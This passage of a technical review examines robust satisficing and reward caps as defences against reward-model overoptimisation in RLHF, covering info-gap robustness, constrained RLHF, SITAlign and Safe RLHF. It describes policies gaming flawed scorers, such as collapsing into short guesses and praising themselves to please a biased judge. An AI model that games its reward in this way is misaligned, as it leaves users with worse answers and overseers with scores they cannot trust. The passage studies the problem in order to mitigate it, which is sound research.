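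### From Simon to robust satisficing

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to explain how people make decisions. People have limited information and limited ability to process it, so they settle for an option that is good enough. On this account, people satisfice only because of these limits, and anyone who could find the best option should take it.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that aiming for good enough, or satisficing, is often the better strategy even for someone who can do all the calculations. Their example is a student choosing between six colleges. The student lists what matters, such as the biology programme, location and social life, gives each a weight, scores every college on each from 1 to 10, and adds up the weighted scores. The scores may be wrong, and so may the weights, since a seventeen-year-old's interests change.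 Some influences, such as a roommate or the departure of the best professor, can't be scored at all. If the numbers are wrong, the college with the highest total may not be the one most likely to turn out well.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend robust satisficing. A student choosing a college first decides what would be good enough, then picks the college that stays good enough under the widest range of errors. They consider this method most suitable when nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to the errors. Reward designers are often in that position, because they can measure how often a judge is wrong about today's outputs but not how often it will be wrong about the outputs that training later produces.

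### How much error can an option tolerate?

Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, gives the idea a formula, called info-gap robustness. Let $G(x,u)$ be the outcome of option $x$ when the error is $u$, and let $Q(h)$ contain every error up to size $h$. For a target $\tau$, the robustness of the option is

$$\hat h(x,\tau) = \max\Big\{h : \min_{u \in Q(h)} G(x,u) \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

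The inner minimum is the worst outcome that an error of size $h$ or less can cause. The robustness is the largest $h$ for which even that outcome meets the target.

Suppose option A has a predicted outcome of 10 but loses 3 for each unit of error, while option B has a predicted outcome of 8 and loses 1. A could be a policy trained hard on a scorer that may be inaccurate, and B one trained less hard on it. An option's robustness is the largest error at which its outcome is still at least $\tau$, which is $(10-\tau)/3$ for A and $8-\tau$ for B.

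| Target | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 2 | B |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 7.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | A |
| 9 | 0.33 | Misses the target | A |
| 10 | 0 | Misses the target | Neither |

The ranking flips at a target of 7. Someone who needs only 6 should choose B, although A has the higher predicted outcome. Someone who needs 9 has to choose A, which reaches 9 only if the error is very small. In the last row, A reaches 10 only if there is no error. Ben-Haim points out that, in general, demanding the best outcome the model predicts leaves no margin for error.

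A more familiar cautious rule assumes a particular size of error and chooses the option with the best worst case. If the error could be as large as 2, A might deliver only 4 and B would deliver at least 6, so this rule picks B. It picks B even for someone who needs 9, which B can never provide. Ben-Haim suggests choosing between the two rules based on whether the possible size of the error or the required outcome is better known. Reward designers may know better what counts as an acceptable answer than how wrong a judge can be.

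Researchers in operations research use a different formula. They choose the option with the smallest $k$ that satisfies

$$\tau - G(x,u) \le k \times (\text{size of } u) \quad \text{for every possible error } u.$$

In *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024), the error is the gap between the true probability distribution and the one estimated from data, and $k$ limits how far the result can miss its target for a gap of a given size. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that in earlier numerical studies, robust satisficing solutions beat those from robust optimisation, which guards against the worst case within a fixed range of errors.

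The two formulas can rank the options differently. If errors can be arbitrarily large, $k$ is 3 for A and 1 for B at any target up to 8. At a target of 7.5, B has the smaller $k$, but A has the greater info-gap robustness. This is because A still meets the target under larger errors than B does, while B misses by less when the error is very large.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) extends the formula to several objectives. Each objective has its own target and $k$, and the best option has the lowest weighted sum of the $k$'s. Designers who satisfice therefore still have to choose weights, for example by deciding how much missing the safety target matters compared with missing the brevity target.

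A more robust option is not always more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim proves that it is under certain conditions. It is sufficient, for example, that the outcome depends on a single uncertain number and always gets worse as that number rises, and that the number is equally uncertain whichever option is chosen. If A and B face the same error, B is at least as likely as A to reach 6, because any error that still lets A reach 6 also lets B reach it. But if they rely on different scorers, and A's error never exceeds 1 while B's sometimes reaches 3, A will always reach 6 and B sometimes won't, even though B tolerates more error.

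### Does robust satisficing rely on hidden probabilities?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses two challenges to robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy. It focuses on Robust Decision-Making, a method from the research organisation RAND that simulates each policy in many possible futures. One study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together, starting from 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. The aim was to find policies that never did much worse than the best policy for the same future.

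One challenge is that a measure of robustness may implicitly rely on probabilities. Suppose one policy is acceptable in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures and another in 700. Preferring the first because of those counts seems to treat the futures as about equally likely, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how likely they are. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this challenge may be answerable. It doesn't arise when one policy is acceptable in every future where its rival is, and in some others too, because that policy is more robust however the futures are weighted.

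Info-gap robustness, which Mogensen and Thorstad set aside, has a similar problem. It doesn't count futures, but someone still has to decide which errors to treat as equally large. A two-point error is far more plausible for a safety judge than for a program that counts words, and a measure that treats the two errors as equal could favour the wrong policy.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should satisfice, since a person can care about robustness and still want the best result, for instance by choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each possible future is like a voter who approves every policy that would be good enough in that future. They argue that robust satisficing has virtues like those that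 supporters claim for approval voting.

Aiming for good enough could help with a faulty scorer, because a single enormous score counts as only one approval and can't outweigh the others. Suppose three scorers give one answer 30, 2 and 2, and another answer 6, 6 and 6. The first answer has the higher sum, 34 to 18, but if a score of at least 5 counts as an approval, the second wins by three approvals to one. The drawback is that answers scoring 6, 6, 6 and 9, 9, 9 would tie.

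Mogensen and Thorstad also mention an argument that a policy which does acceptably in all the foreseen futures may be more likely to avoid catastrophe in unforeseen ones. They are unsure whether to endorse it. By analogy, setting thresholds on a reward's listed dimensions might also protect a dimension that the designers forgot.

### What happens when credit stops at a threshold?

The simplest way to satisfice in training is to cap the credit for each dimension:

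$$R = \sum_k w_k \min(r_k, \tau_k).$$

Suppose the clarity scorer discussed earlier adds a point for each heading, clarity has a weight of 0.2 and a cap of 7, and an answer starts with a clarity score of 6. Without the cap, each heading adds 0.2 to the reward until the score reaches 10. With the cap, only the first heading raises the reward. If further headings take space from the reasoning and lower correctness, they now reduce the reward.

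A cap can also limit the damage from an omitted dimension. In the ten-unit example, a policy that maximises two listed dimensions gives them five units each and leaves nothing for the third, so the logarithmic total is minus infinity. If credit on each listed dimension stops at three units, four units are left over. If those go to the third dimension, the total is 3.58, close to the best possible 3.61. The cap only removes the incentive to take these units from the third dimension and doesn't reward putting them there, so it works best if the starting policy already handles that dimension well and a penalty on drift keeps the policy close to that behaviour.

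The cap fails if the scorer wrongly scores an answer as reaching the threshold. The table shows the credit for clarity in three cases.

| True clarity | Scorer's mark | Credit without cap | Credit with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The cap removes the third answer's advantage over the first, but it also makes all three tie. If unclear answers are easier to write, or score better on another dimension, the policy has a strong incentive to write them. A scorer that is too strict causes a different problem. If it marks every answer two points too low, the policy keeps increasing clarity until its true value is 9, which is higher than the designers intended.

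Many methods apply the threshold to a policy's average score instead of to each answer, which is a weaker constraint. If 90% of a policy's answers score 7.7 for safety and 10% score 0.7, the average is 7, so the policy meets a threshold of 7 even though one answer in ten is dangerous.

### Finding where each score stops being useful

A threshold is most useful if it marks the point where a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues looked for these points in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), in an early experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model wrote the next reply in an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers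 used the average of several other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality.

Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each of two rewards alone, without penalizing drift. Both times, true quality rose and then fell, and they called the reward's score at the peak its proxy point. They then used all the runs to fit quality as a function of both scores. The fitted quality was highest at a different pair of scores from the two separate proxy points.

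A toy formula shows how this can happen. Let two scores $x$ and $y$ affect quality by

$$x + y - \tfrac12\,(x^2 + y^2 + xy).$$

If $y$ stays at 0, quality peaks at $x = 1$, and the same holds for $y$ when $x$ is 0. The last term makes raising one score more harmful when the other is high, as might happen if both scorers reward longer answers. Raising both scores to 1 gives a quality of 0.5, no better than raising only one of them. The best combination is two-thirds for each, which gives 0.67. Replacing or retraining one scorer can therefore make the threshold on another wrong.

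To make the policy stop at the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training. Each score's weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the score is below its target and falls once the score is above it. They tried several versions:

| Goal | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the starting model | Each score at least at its proxy point | Better than ordinary training |
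| Stay close to the starting model | Each score exactly at its proxy point | Slightly better still by the end |
| Maximise the weighted sum | Each score no higher than its proxy point | Less stable, and worse than the first two |

A weight can become negative with exact targets, so overshooting lowers the reward, but it can only fall to zero with minimum targets. With minimum targets, the intent score drifted past its proxy point while training continued on the other scores. The comparison with ordinary training was reasonably fair because ordinary training used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number the researchers had used to find the proxy points. The version with exact targets also deteriorated less when they trained for three times as long.

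The thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. A scorer that rates responses 10% too high has almost the same effect as a threshold set too low, so these results suggest that even a modest scoring error reduces the benefit. The joint proxy points also worked better than the separate ones.

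Finding proxy points requires some access to true quality, which designers lack. Moskovitz and colleagues made the process more efficient with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, but it still has to check true quality repeatedly. They also warn that their problem was easy to search because it had only two rewards and a small range of workable thresholds.

The weights can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model and found that the smooth function bounding the weights kept them high for too long after the model reached its target. It replaced that function with a simple limit.

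### Applying thresholds while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which applies thresholds without any further training. As the model writes, SITAlign samples ten candidates for the next token and estimates how a finished answer starting with each would score on every dimension. It then changes the probability of candidate $z$ to

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[Q_1(z) + \lambda_2 Q_2(z) + \dots + \lambda_N Q_N(z)\big]\Big),$$

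where $\pi_0(z)$ is the original probability, $Q_1$ the estimated score on the main dimension and the other $Q$'s the scores on dimensions with thresholds. A weight $\lambda_k$ is zero if its threshold is already met with room to spare.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely and $\beta = 1$. One scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and the other scores the reverse. Without a threshold, the model would choose the helpful candidate 73% of the time, and the average safety score would be 0.27. Meeting a safety threshold of 0.5 requires $\lambda_2 = 1$, which makes the candidates equally likely again. Because the threshold applies to the average, the model would still choose the unsafe candidate half the time.

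SITAlign chose its safety threshold by having GPT-4 check answers at different scores from a harmlessness reward model, on a range from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so SITAlign took −12 as good enough. Up to 10% of passing answers were therefore harmful in GPT-4's judgment, even before any search for answers that fool the reward model.

They compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted combination of the scores, on three tasks:

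| Main dimension | Dimension with a threshold |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source |

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. SITAlign's answers won or tied more often than the weighted method's on the main dimension in all three tasks, by 22.3% for helpfulness in the first and about 10% in the second. The weighted method did better on the dimension with the threshold. Some of SITAlign's lead therefore comes from accepting less harmlessness, and the weighted method might have closed part of the gap with different weights. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, while the gain in harmlessness levelled off, which supports not raising the threshold past some point.

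SITAlign's guarantees are weaker than the thresholds suggest. Two theorems limit how far it can fall below the ideal policy on a single number that combines the main score with all the constraints, so a policy can do well on that number and still miss a threshold. Another result limits the drift from the original model, but the limit grows with the length of the answer. With all other constants set to 1, the limit for a 100-token answer is a KL divergence of 101, which rules out very little. The theorems also take the scores as given. The researchers leave for future work whether satisficing reduces reward hacking.

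### Better ways to meet a threshold

Most later work tries to make models meet their thresholds more reliably. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score below a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that require high confidence that the policy is safe, or that constrain the whole distribution of harmfulness scores. The second approach addresses cases where a good average hides a few terrible answers.

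Another weakness of Lagrangian training is that its guarantees often apply only to the average of all the policies that training passes through, not to the final policy, which is the one developers use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) emphasises this weakness and proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the training algorithm so that the final policy converges.

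These methods can meet a threshold almost exactly. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximised a safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.647. Before optimisation, helpfulness on the training data was −0.887. Afterwards it was −0.648, less than 0.001 short of the threshold, and on new prompts it was −0.629. Safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. But both scores came from the learned reward models used in the optimisation. If the helpfulness model had a bias, the policy could have met the threshold just as precisely without becoming more helpful.

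### Thresholds that made no difference

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against relying on thresholds. They used a Lagrangian constraint on brevity, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues' method, but both Qwen models still collapsed into short guesses.

The update rule helps explain why. After each batch, the weight on brevity changed by 0.05 times the gap between the required share of short answers, which was half, and the actual share. Once every answer is short, the weight falls by only 0.025 per batch, so the policy keeps earning reward for guesses for about 20 more batches. A negative weight on brevity might have reversed this if it had come early enough. But once all the answers in a group are short, they all get the same brevity reward, whatever the weight.

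Li and colleagues came closest to testing a threshold on a deliberately corrupted dimension when they rewarded negative answers. Their constraint required half the answers to be negative, though only about 5% of the problems had a negative solution. A policy that only just met this requirement could have answered the other half normally and kept about half its accuracy. The table compares that with the actual results.

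| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Half of that | Accuracy with the constraint | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.0% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 25.2% | 3.5% | 91.9% |

Nearly half of the lost accuracy therefore came from overshooting the threshold, which satisficing is supposed to prevent. The rest would have been lost just by meeting a threshold on a useless score. Both Llama models also lost most of their accuracy with this constraint. This was not a full test of the method that worked for GPT-2, because Li and colleagues chose the threshold in advance instead of looking for the point where the score stops being useful. They also set only a minimum, with no penalty for exceeding it. Their main goal was correctness, and nothing kept the policy close to the starting model.

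Very few other experiments have tested satisficing with a corrupted score. The priority rule in Smith and colleagues' grid worlds relied on a threshold for side effects, and it failed on three of the four tasks when the side-effect score was a tenth of its proper size. Moskovitz and colleagues moved their thresholds by 10% but did not bias a scorer, and the SITAlign experiments used no corrupted scores. None of the language-model experiments gave one dimension a known bias, capped its credit, and measured the effect on the others.

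CHERRL, the environment with a deliberately biased judge, would suit such a test, though a cap could backfire there. The judge adds 0.5 for self-praise to a clean score between 0 and 1. If credit stopped at 0.8, a self-praising answer with a clean score of 0.3 would receive the maximum credit, and training would not push the policy to improve it. Without the cap, the policy would still praise itself, but better answers would score higher.
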